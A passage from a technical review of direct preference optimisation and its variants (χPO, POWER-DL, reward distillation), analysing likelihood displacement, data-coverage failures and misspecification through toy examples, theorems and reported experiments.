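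The constant $V$ has the same role here as $R'$ had for RLHF. χPO's loss contains only the ratios of compared responses, so for a tabular policy it still allows a response missing from the data to have any probability (own calculation). The theorem excludes this by assuming that the implicit rewards of any two responses, seen or unseen, differ by at most $V$. The same kind of limit would help DPO much less, because DPO's ratios would still be exponential in $V/\beta$.

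In an example with four responses, an ordinary response worth 0.5 has a reference probability of 1/2. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, have a probability of $1/(2n)$ each. The fourth is worth 0 and has the remaining probability. The learner knows all of this except which rare response is the good one. About 13% of the time, $n$ pairs contain neither rare response (own calculation), so the learner has to guess.

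Suppose the guess is wrong, with $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$. The DPO policy then gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time, and its expected reward is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference. The χPO policy gives the ordinary response 99% of the time, and its expected reward is 0.497. Raising $\beta$ to 0.15 mostly fixes the problem for DPO, bringing its expected reward to 0.47 (own calculation). Huang and colleagues rule out this fix by adding another prompt, on which the ordinary response is only slightly better than the others. On that prompt, a large $\beta$ keeps the policy too close to the reference. On the combined problem, DPO's shortfall shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$ for any $\beta$, while χPO's shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

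Two-stage RLHF with a KL penalty and the same candidate rewards would reach the same policy as DPO. The example is therefore evidence against the KL penalty, not against skipping the reward model. Huang and colleagues also give a version of RLHF with a chi-squared penalty, whose guarantee doesn't involve $V$ because developers can bound an explicit reward directly.

Their experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR, with GPT-4o as the judge.

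| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of $\beta = 0.05$ and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO is much better when the regularisation is weak or training is long, as the theory predicts. But Huang and colleagues found that large ratios made training unstable, so in the experiments they replaced $z + \log z$ with a more general function. It has two extra parameters, which they tuned for χPO and which DPO doesn't have.

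### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

A simpler and more common remedy adds a term to the DPO loss that rewards the policy for keeping certain responses probable, either responses from the reference model or the preferred responses in the data. Fisch and colleagues, among others, have proposed versions of it. The theory behind it starts from the cautious goal of finding the policy with the best worst-case performance across all rewards that fit the data. That is hard to compute, so the derivation swaps the order of the two optimisations. It first finds the least favourable reward, assuming that the policy will respond optimally, and then takes the optimal policy for that reward.

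Huang and colleagues show that the swap can remove the policy's caution. In the four-response example, a cautious policy gives the ordinary response, which is worth 0.5 whichever rare response is good. After the swap, the learner must choose one of the two candidate rewards, and its policy favors one of the rare responses. The supervised term doesn't favor either one because the reference gives both the same probability. DPO with the extra term therefore fails just as plain DPO does.

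The swap is valid if the class of rewards is convex, meaning it contains the average of any two of its members. The average of the two candidates would score both rare responses at 0.5, the same as the ordinary one. At $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy for that average gives the ordinary response 99.8% of the time (own calculation). Classes of neural networks are not convex in general, so the theory doesn't justify the supervised term for language models, though the term may still help in practice.

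### Two types of reward hacking

All of these guarantees assume that the preference pairs come from the reference model. Developers often use public datasets of responses written by other models, so a response that the reference model often produces can be rare in the data. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. In Type I reward hacking, a bad response with few comparisons looks good by chance, and training makes it more common. In Type II, a good response with few comparisons looks bad by chance, and training makes a good starting model worse.

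Their examples have three responses, and logits restricted to between 0 and 1. For Type I, the rewards can be 1, 1 and 0, with a reference whose logits are also 1, 1 and 0. This reference is already the best policy in the class. Nearly all of the $N$ comparisons are between the two good responses, and each comparison has a $1/N$ chance of being between the first response and the bad one. The chance of exactly one such comparison is at least 37%, and the bad response wins it 27% of the time. The probability that both happen is therefore at least 10%, however large the dataset. DPO then pushes the bad response's logit to its maximum, so the policy becomes uniform and the expected reward falls from 0.84 to 0.67 (own calculation from their formulas).

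The Type II example has rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and a reference model that gives the good response a probability of 0.58. The good response loses its only comparison, and DPO lowers its probability to 0.33. IPO with $\beta$ up to 1 and DPO with a supervised term also fail on this example.

χPO fails in both examples when $\beta$ is small, up to 1/3 for Type I and up to 1 for Type II. This doesn't contradict its guarantee. In the Type I example the reference gives the bad response a probability of 0.16, but the data hardly ever include it, so the ratio to the reference says little about what the annotators saw.

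Rashidinejad and Tian consider the failures they describe more realistic than the earlier ones. They object that Song and colleagues rely on events whose probability approaches zero, and that Huang and colleagues let a policy's parameters change for responses with no samples, which gradient descent wouldn't do. Their own examples involve a real vote and happen with a fixed probability. The limits on the logits make the damage look smaller, because without them a single vote has no finite optimum. But these examples don't separate DPO from RLHF either, because a reward model with a matching class would learn the same thing from the same vote (own calculation).

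Their remedy, POWER-DL, combines POWER for Type I with dynamic labels (DL) for Type II. POWER weights each log-probability by the inverse of the response's length, drops the reference model from the loss, and adds a supervised term on preferred responses. It recovers the best policy in the Type I example but not in the Type II example. Its derivation also swaps the order of optimizing the policy and the reward, and needs a condition close to the convexity that Huang and colleagues consider unrealistic. With dynamic labels, each pair's label moves during training towards the value that would make the pair's gradient zero. A pair with many comparisons pulls the policy to the observed preference before the label has moved far, but when a pair has few comparisons, the label reaches that value first and the policy stays near its starting point.

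On AlpacaEval 2, POWER-DL had a higher length-corrected win rate than DPO in all four main settings, for example 31.5% against 18.5% for Llama-3-8B trained on HelpSteer2, a small public preference dataset. χPO's results in the same experiments fit the theory well. χPO did much worse than DPO in the two settings where other models wrote the responses, with 11.1% against 18.5% and 13.2% against 22.5%. In the two settings where the starting model wrote the responses, as χPO's guarantee requires, χPO scored 42.1% against DPO's 40.9% in one and tied with DPO at about 44.2% in the other.

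## A word-count model in which the preferred response loses probability

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the same weights for every token of every response, so no response has its own parameter. Training that makes a phrase more probable in one response therefore tends to make it more probable in others, including responses that nobody rated.

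*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured this on 64 prompts. One gradient step on a single preference pair raised the probability of the preferred response and of other responses with a similar meaning. It lowered the probability of the rejected response and barely changed that of unrelated responses. When training used many pairs together, their effects interfered with each other.

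In the tabular examples so far, gradient descent from a uniform reference never raised the probability of an unseen response. When responses share parameters, gradient descent can raise that probability, and the preferred response can lose probability as a result.

### Optimal policies that almost never give a preferred response

Fisch and colleagues begin with a tabular policy and a dataset in which no response appears in two pairs and each pair has one label. The DPO loss is then a sum of unrelated terms, one per pair. Every optimum has an infinite log-ratio gap on every pair, as with the single unanimous label (their Proposition 1). A policy is optimal exactly when it gives every rejected response a probability of zero and every preferred response a probability above zero, however small (their Corollary 1).

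With two preference pairs and one unseen response, a policy that gives each preferred response a probability of 0.001, each rejected response zero and the unseen response 0.998 has a DPO loss of zero (own calculation). Fisch and colleagues argue that these assumptions are more realistic than they look, because labels are scarce and policies have far more parameters than there are pairs.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result from the RLHF objective. They show that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose KL penalty covers only the responses in the data. If some unseen response has at least as high a reward as the rated ones, every optimum of the weaker objective gives each rated response at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability. The bound is $1/e$ because the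 KL penalty uses the function $z\log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability, and this function is lowest at $z = 1/e$.

Pipano and colleagues' remedy, SquaredPO, uses $(\log z)^2/2$, which is lowest at $z = 1$. They report that it reduces the fall in probability and performs about as well as DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But its loss still contains only the ratios of the two rated responses, so it also has minimisers in which both responses are rare (own calculation).

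A tabular policy that starts from a uniform reference doesn't reach these bad optima, so Fisch and colleagues also study a policy with shared parameters.

### The word-count model

Their second policy is a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. It has one parameter $\theta_i$ per token, and the probability of a text depends only on how often each token occurs in it. For texts of $n$ tokens,

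$$\log\pi_\theta(y) = \sum_i c_i(y)\,\theta_i - n\log\sum_i e^{\theta_i},$$

where $c_i(y)$ is the number of times token $i$ occurs in $y$.

Three tokens, a, b and c, make nine possible two-token texts. Someone prefers "ab" to "ac". The token a occurs once in both texts, so its parameter cancels from the DPO loss. Gradient descent from zero raises the parameter of b and lowers that of c by the same amount, so the parameters of a, b and c are $(0, t, -t)$, where $t$ grows during training. The table shows training from a uniform reference (own calculation).

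| $t$ | "ab" (preferred) | "ac" (rejected) | "bb" (unrated) | DPO loss at $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.002 |

The loss falls at every step, but from $t = 0.83$ onwards the preferred text, "ab", loses probability. By then b is so probable that its further gains take too much probability from a, which "ab" also contains. The text "bb" gains the most because it contains the favoured token twice.

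Fisch and colleagues prove two general versions of this result. Proposition 2 states that an upper bound on the preferred text's probability never rises during training. In the example the bound is $e^{-t}$, which starts at 1, so the probability can rise before it falls. They also state that the bound falls strictly whenever the two texts have different word counts, which isn't quite right. If someone prefers "bb" to "aa", the bound stays at 1 and the probability of "bb" keeps rising (own calculation).

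According to Proposition 3, probability moves from the preferred text towards a text that repeats a single token, the one whose count in the preferred text most exceeds its count in the rejected text. In the example, "bb" becomes $e^t$ times as probable as "ab". The shift is faster when the two texts are similar, so a developer who stops early to protect similar pairs will undertrain on the others.

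The example also works with finite rewards. If only 80% of people prefer "ab", the DPO loss is lowest when the log-ratio gap is $\ln 4/\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, training stops at $t = 0.69$, where "ab" has a probability of 0.16. At $\beta = 0.1$, it stops at $t = 6.9$, where "ab" has a probability of 0.001 and "bb" has 0.998 (own calculation).

Whether two-stage RLHF avoids this loss of probability depends on the reward model. If the reward model also counts words and starts from zero weights, the same 80% preference gives "ab" a score of 0.69 and "bb" a score of 1.39, and RLHF ends at exactly the DPO policy. A reward model with a separate score for every text gives "ab" 0.69 and "ac" −0.69, and leaves the other seven texts at zero. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best word-count policy for those scores gives "ab" a probability of 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25 for any word-count policy (own calculation).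 A separate reward model therefore helps here only if it can score "ab" independently of "bb", which the policy's own parameters can't do.

### Likelihood displacement

Real language models take word order into account, but their preferred responses also often become less probable during DPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement*. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while training lowers the loss. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

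Researchers looked for the simplest setting in which DPO lowers the probability of the preferred response. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer with one token whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten different prompts. The preferred token's probability fell in every run.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Fall in the preferred token's probability | Some tokens that gained |
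|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |

These are the largest falls during training, averaged over the ten prompts. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the lost probability mostly went to other spellings of yes, which is harmless. When the preferred and dispreferred tokens had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

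To choose a token, a model scores each one in the vocabulary by comparing that token's vector with its hidden state, which represents the text so far. DPO pushes the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which raises the score of any token whose vector points in a similar direction.

Suppose the vectors are single numbers on a scale of agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. "No" minus "Never" is then +1, which points toward "Yes". If all three start with equal probability and the hidden state moves one unit in that direction, "Yes" rises to 0.84, while "No" falls to 0.11 and "Never" to 0.04 (own calculation). "No" is now more probable than "Never", which matches the preference label.

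For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To compute it, they add up the hidden states along each response, take the inner product of the two sums and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with CHES scores that differed between sets. The preferred responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and gained probability in sets with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the loss. As in the word-count model, training on similar pairs can lower the preferred response's probability, but counting shared words is a poor way to find those pairs in a real network.

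In their most worrying experiment, they had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as preferred, and trained each model with DPO on its own answers. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, like "No" and "Never". Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to make the models refuse.

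The models wrote these responses themselves, so poor coverage by the reference policy can't explain the result. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than the filtering did. IPO produced similar displacement in the one-token tests, so the effect isn't specific to DPO's unbounded rewards. Razin and colleagues did not run two-stage RLHF on the same pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a separate reward model would have kept the refusals.

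### The dispersion effect

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) describe a similar pattern in *3D-Properties*. The rejected response's probability drops sharply, the preferred response's probability then declines too, and unseen responses gain probability. They call this gain the dispersion effect. Their toy policy was a three-layer neural network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the data. Before DPO, each of the eight responses in the data had a probability of 0.12, which leaves 0.02 for each unseen one (own calculation).

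Over 2,000 epochs, the probability of the preferred responses rose and then fell, while the probability of the unseen responses increased. The effect was mildest when the network initially gave both the preferred and the rejected responses a high probability, as it would if it had generated them itself.

Yan and colleagues explain the pattern using the gradients of the loss with respect to the two responses' probabilities. The rejected response's gradient is $\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$ times as large as the preferred one's, and this ratio grows very large as the rejected response becomes rare. They contrast this with a reward model, whose gradients for the two scores are always equal and opposite.

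The comparison is uneven because a reward corresponds to a log-probability, not a probability. With respect to the two log-probabilities, DPO's gradients are also equal and opposite, both of size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ (own calculation). Yan and colleagues find in an appendix that the gradients for individual tokens have the same scale on both sides. The remaining part of their explanation is that preferred and rejected responses share tokens and patterns, which is also why the preferred response loses probability in the word-count model.

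They then trained two Baichuan2 models, with 13 and 33 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. In one setting, the larger model generated both the preferred and rejected responses. In the others, the preferred response, the rejected one, or both came from elsewhere. These are the larger model's average log-probabilities per token before and after DPO.

| Source of preferred / rejected response | Preferred | Rejected |
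|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 / Baichuan2 | −0.360 to −0.363 | −0.363 to −0.367 |
| Dataset / Baichuan2 | −1.431 to −1.273 | −0.353 to −0.425 |
| Baichuan2 / Qwen | −0.346 to −0.344 | −1.120 to −1.433 |
| Dataset / Qwen | −1.284 to −1.227 | −1.145 to −1.223 |

In both the smaller and larger models, the preferred responses lost probability only when Baichuan2 had written both responses. Yet this setting gave the best results, raising the share of answers with full marks from 32.2% to 37.1% for the smaller model and from 44.5% to 47.5% for the larger one. The preferred responses gained probability in the settings that did worse, so the decline seen in the toy network can't explain those settings' weaker scores.

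Yan and colleagues also compared DPO with PPO on writing Chinese poems and slogans. PPO scored higher on six of the seven criteria, such as rhythm and tone pattern. This fits their view that a reward model avoids the problem, but the test doesn't separate the effect of dispersion from the effects of other differences between the methods.

### When the fall is harmless

Some fall is unavoidable if the reference policy already produces the preferred responses. *From r to Q* (2024) derives this from an identity that holds for any policy:

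$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

The left side is the average implicit reward of responses drawn from the reference. The right side is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. In the earlier example, where the policy's probabilities moved from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, the average log-ratio is −0.22 (own calculation), even though the preferred response gained probability.

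Developers commonly fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses before running DPO. If the reference then reproduces their distribution, the preferred responses are typical samples from it, and their average log-probability has to fall during DPO. On the TL;DR summaries, *From r to Q* reports that the implicit rewards of both responses fell during DPO when the reference had been fine-tuned this way. Without that fine-tuning, the preferred responses' implicit rewards stayed above zero. The identity also applies to a policy trained by RLHF, so the fall alone is not evidence that the two methods have diverged. However, the paper warns that DPO then moves probability from all the data towards extrapolated responses, which could cause overfitting.

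The lost probability may also move to better responses. DPO can extrapolate correctly to a good response outside the data, as in the earlier linear example, and many sentences can be reworded without making them worse. Even a slight change in wording habits can make a long response much less probable. The smaller Baichuan2 model's average log-probability fell by only 0.05 per token in its best setting, but over 200 tokens that makes a response about 22,000 times less probable (own calculation).

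In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Shi, Land and colleagues tested whether keeping preferred responses probable improves a model. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings for each. Neither a higher probability for the preferred responses nor a wider gap over the rejected ones reliably led to more wins against other models. Models that gave preferred responses slightly lower probabilities produced more varied output and did better on new prompts, while those that gave them higher probabilities recalled facts better.

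Two warning signs have been proposed that the preferred response's probability has fallen too far, both based on the ten most probable next tokens. One is that the probabilities of these tokens become less even, after becoming more even earlier in training. The other is that their combined probability shrinks, so the model more often picks a token from outside the ten.

### When it ends in collapse

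*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the probability displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply, and reduces it by regularising the loss. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which preferred, rejected and unrelated responses all lose probability to outputs that were already likely. The gap between preferred and rejected responses can still widen while this happens.

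Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) report the closest real counterpart to "bb" in *ECHO*. They trained Llama-2-7B to rank responses about driving situations, using a loss based on the average log-probability per token, with no reference model. The model put the best response first in 99.5% of unseen lists. But almost every text it generated repeated one token, "textt", which had absorbed 89% of the probability that other tokens lost. With the same loss, 14 of 17 base models collapsed in a similar way.

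A shift in the model's hidden states caused the collapse. The shift was nearly the same for preferred and rejected responses and lowered both scores by similar amounts, so it hardly changed the loss, much as the token a cancels in the word-count model. When Li and colleagues added the shift to an untrained copy of the model, the copy collapsed too. Random shifts of the same size did not make it collapse.

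Standard DPO did not collapse. On UltraFeedback, a separate reward model scored DPO's outputs higher than the base model's on 68% of prompts, and on 66% after three times as much training. Li and colleagues attribute this to how far each loss widens the log-probability gap per token before its gradient nearly vanishes. The limit was about 42 for their per-token loss but only 0.3 for DPO, which spreads the gap over a whole response of about 180 tokens. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent the collapse.

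By the same measure, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ has a limit of 25 per token for two-token texts and 50 for one-token answers (own calculation). Such short responses make the word-count example and the "No" over "Never" experiments much harsher than ordinary chat training. The lost refusals are still a counterexample, because those responses were full answers.

### Reward distillation

Fisch and colleagues propose keeping DPO's simple training while bringing back an explicit reward model. They first fit a reward model $r$ to the preference pairs in the usual way. They then train the policy so that its implicit reward differences match the explicit ones:

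$$L_{\text{distill}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)}\left[\Big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta\,h_\pi(x,y_1,y_2)\Big)^2\right].$$

The reward model can score all the responses once, before policy training begins, so the policy never has to generate text. The reward model and the policy can differ in size. The loss needs no preference labels, so developers can add pairs that nobody has rated. Because the scores are finite, the target for every log-ratio gap is also finite.

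Their Theorem 1 states that the minimiser is the RLHF optimum for $r$, provided that the policy can be any distribution and the training pairs cover every possible response. Both conditions matter in the word-count model. With the reward model that has a separate score for each text, $\beta = 0.1$ and the 80% preference, distilling on the rated pair alone reproduces the DPO policy, which gives "ab" a probability of 0.001. Distilling on all pairs of texts gives "ab" 0.16 and "bb" 0.50. This is still below the 0.24 that RLHF gives "ab", because a word-count policy can't match all the scores and the squared error weights every text equally (own calculation).

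### The pessimistic version

A distilled policy reproduces the reward model's mistakes, so Fisch and colleagues also consider a set of plausible reward models. They look for the policy with the largest improvement over the reference, minus the KL penalty, when that quantity is measured with whichever reward model in the set makes it smallest. They claim in Theorem 2 that this policy is always the RLHF optimum for one of the reward models in the set, and that among those optima it is the $\pi$ with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$.

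The proof swaps the order of maximising over policies and minimising over rewards, a step that Huang and colleagues criticised in related methods. The swap fails for a finite set of reward models. Suppose the reference gives A and B probability 0.5 each, one reward model scores them 1 and −1, and another scores them −1 and 1. The cautious choice is to stay at the reference, where the worst case is zero. At $\beta = 1$, the theorem's policy instead gives one response probability 0.88, and its worst case is −1.09 (own calculation).

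The practical loss is still a reasonable heuristic. It adds $\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ to the distillation loss for the reward model that the policy matches best. This divergence averages over the reference policy's responses and becomes large when $\pi$ gives them low probability, so it directly opposes the fall in probability. Fisch and colleagues also add this term to ordinary DPO and call the result p-DPO.

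The term makes the optimum finite, but a small weight may not be enough to prevent "bb" from taking nearly all the probability. In the word-count example with a unanimous label, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, training stops only at $t = 11$, when "bb" has more than 99.9% of the probability (own calculation).

For a single pair, p-DPO and IPO both have a finite target gap, but extra evidence affects them differently. If a beats b and b beats c, IPO sets the gap between a and c to $1/\beta$. Adding a vote for a over c shrinks that gap to $2/(3\beta)$, even though the new vote is consistent with the others. In simulations by Fisch and colleagues, p-DPO's solution hardly changed.

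### The summarisation test

To compare the methods, Fisch and colleagues trained an "oracle" reward model on the TL;DR preferences and used it to relabel every pair, so that they knew the true reward. They drew training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. The oracle tended to favour longer summaries, so the sets in which shorter summaries usually won showed the opposite length preference.

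The experiment compared DPO, IPO, p-DPO and three distilled variants trained on each set, with $\beta$ tuned separately for each method. One variant distilled a single reward model, and another added the pessimistic term. The third, e-DPO, used five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. The measure was the improvement in oracle reward over the model before preference training.

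All three distilled variants beat DPO and IPO when the longer summary won at most half the time, and e-DPO generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model did best and again beat both. These differences were statistically significant. p-DPO brought no such benefit, although the pessimistic term made the preferred responses lose less probability. So the summaries did not improve because those responses stayed probable.

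This is good evidence for an explicit reward model because it separates the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning. The single-model variant used the same 30,000 pairs as DPO and no newly generated text, so its advantage must come from replacing the labels with a reward model's scores. Razin and colleagues, who compared implicit and explicit reward models, suggest that such scores might be better because implicit reward models rely more on superficial cues in the tokens.

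The test also favoured reward models in some ways. The policies and reward models all started from the same small model, PaLM 2 XS, so the learned reward models may have imitated the oracle more easily than they would imitate people. e-DPO's success depended on knowing that length was the problem. Its policy was often closest to a reward model with the opposite length bias to the training data, whereas an ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model's training did not improve results.

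With no bias added, e-DPO's advantage over DPO was small. On a helpfulness preference dataset, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, e-DPO beat the starting model on 65.8% of prompts and DPO did so on 64.2%. Directly against DPO, e-DPO won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while the variant with a single reward model tied with DPO at 48.2% each.

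## A one-parameter policy that goes wrong with unlimited data

Most of the failures so far come from limited data, such as a single vote or a response that nobody compared. Gopalan and colleagues describe a failure that more data can't fix. They give DPO unlimited votes on every pair, assume that the votes follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly, and let training reach the lowest possible loss, so any remaining failure must come from the policy class. If no policy in the class has the true reward as its implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt, the model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the votes.

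### DPO as a projection

With unlimited votes, the DPO loss is a cross-entropy between the true preference rates and the rates that the policy predicts. A cross-entropy is a KL divergence plus a term that doesn't depend on the prediction. DPO therefore finds the implicit reward that solves

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big).$$

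Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express, $p^*$ is the true preference rate, and $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times people compared the two responses. In their ICLR 2026 slides, Gopalan and colleagues draw $\mathcal{R}$ as a curved surface in the space of all rewards. DPO projects the true reward onto that surface.

A tabular policy can express every reward, so every term in the sum reaches zero and the counts $n$ make no difference. A smaller policy class has to fit some pairs badly, and which pairs it fits badly depends on the counts. But the counts only reflect how the data was collected and contain no information about which response is better.

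This problem of limited capacity differs from the earlier one, in which no set of scores can reproduce the preferences. Wills and colleagues bound DPO's excess loss by the sum of two terms, one for each problem. A larger network shrinks the capacity term but leaves the other unchanged.

In one common type of policy, the logits are a weighted sum of fixed features. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that this policy class contains the unrestricted RLHF optimum if and only if the reward is also a weighted sum of those features, plus a constant for each prompt.

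### Three responses and one parameter

The example has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so B is the best. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta = \frac{1}{e^\theta+e^{-\theta}+1}\,\big(e^\theta,\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\big).$$

The reference policy is $\theta = 0$, which gives each response a probability of 1/3. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$ for A, $-\beta\theta$ for B and 0 for C. A and B both have higher true rewards than C, but the policy can only put one of them above C and the other equally far below it. If the true rewards were 1, 3 and 2 for A, B and C, $\theta = -1/\beta$ would fit them exactly (own calculation).

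Suppose nearly all the votes compare A with C. A wins 73% of them, and DPO matches this rate with $\beta\theta = 1$. This $\theta$ implies that B beats A only 12% of the time. The true rate is 73%, but hardly any votes compare A with B, so the error isn't corrected (own calculation). DPO has made A the most probable response and B, the best one, the least probable.

The table shows the results of different mixes of comparisons at $\beta = 1$. Gopalan and colleagues report the rows with counts of 5, 5, 50 and 10, 10, 10. They subtract 1 from every reward, so their expected rewards are shown here with 1 added back. The other rows were calculated for this report.

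| Comparisons (A–B, B–C, A–C) | $\theta$ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Only A–C | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1.85 |
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 1.90 |
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 |
| Only A–B | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 2.20 |
| Only B–C | −2.00 | 0.02, 0.87, 0.12 | 2.75 |

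All these datasets describe the same people with the same preferences. If A–B and B–C comparisons are equally common, DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction once A–C comparisons make up more than about 65% of the total. In this example, the expected reward falls by at most 0.155 for any $\beta$. A small $\beta$ mainly makes the policy put more probability on the wrong answer. At $\beta = 0.1$ with only A–C comparisons, it almost always answers A, and B's probability is about two in a billion (own calculation).

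Shi and colleagues had already found a case in which DPO with a restricted policy stays at the reference policy. In the example here, DPO ends up with a policy worse than the reference.

### What RLHF does with the same policy

RLHF with the correct reward is limited to the same one-parameter policy class, so it can't reach the unrestricted optimum either. But its expected reward can't fall below the starting value if training finds the optimum within that class, because the class includes the reference policy.

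When $\beta$ is large, the optimum is close to the reference, and Gopalan and colleagues approximate it by

$$\theta^* \approx \theta_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}\,F^{+} g,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the reference's parameter vector and $g$ is the gradient of the expected reward there. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the distribution changes when the parameters change, and $F^{+}$ is its pseudo-inverse. This is a step of the natural policy gradient, an established reinforcement learning method. In the example $g = (2-3)/3 = -1/3$ and $F = 2/3$, so $\theta^* \approx -0.5/\beta$. RLHF makes B more probable, whatever the mix of comparisons.

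A simpler version of the DPO loss shows how the mix matters. For small reward differences, each KL term is roughly proportional to the squared error in the predicted difference. Minimising the weighted squares gives

$$\beta\theta \approx \frac{n_{AC} - 2n_{AB} - 2n_{BC}}{n_{AC} + 4n_{AB} + n_{BC}}.$$

With only A–C comparisons this is 1, and with counts of 5, 5 and 50 it is 0.40. With equal counts it is −3/6, or −0.5, the same as the RLHF approximation. The exact DPO loss gives −0.43 for equal counts because the sigmoid flattens at large differences (own calculation).

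If both responses in every pair are drawn independently from the reference, the least-squares version of DPO gives the large-$\beta$ RLHF solution for any policy class (own derivation). The two match at equal counts here because a uniform reference produces each pair equally often. Equal counts would be wrong for a lopsided reference such as $\theta_0 = 2$, which gives A a probability of 87%. Starting from that reference with $\beta = 1$, equal counts lower the expected reward from 1.90 to 1.87, whereas pairs drawn from the reference raise it to 1.93 (own calculation).

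Gopalan and colleagues assume in their setup that the pairs come from the reference policy, but a uniform reference would not produce ten times as many A–C comparisons as A–B ones. The failure therefore requires pairs from another source, which weakens the example somewhat. The situation is still realistic, since public preference datasets are often such a source, but the example supports collecting pairs from the reference as much as it counts against DPO.

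The comparison with RLHF also depends on the reward model. A reward model that gives each response its own score recovers the differences between 2, 3 and 1 from any mix of comparisons that links all three responses. If the reward model can only give scores of $w$, $-w$ and 0, the same votes give $w$ the same wrong value, and RLHF produces exactly the DPO policy (own calculation).

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about misspecification. They study rewards and policies that are linear in fixed features, and let the true reward lie outside the linear class. RLHF then has a constant extra error that more data can't remove, while DPO's extra error shrinks as $\beta$ does. The conclusions differ mainly because Nika and colleagues' reward model is misspecified too, whereas Gopalan and colleagues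 assume that RLHF learns the reward accurately. In the one-parameter example, though, lowering $\beta$ doesn't fix DPO. With counts in the ratio 5, 5 and 50, a smaller $\beta$ moves the policy towards always answering A, which earns a reward of 2, whereas always answering B would earn 3 (own calculation).

### Why full coverage does not help

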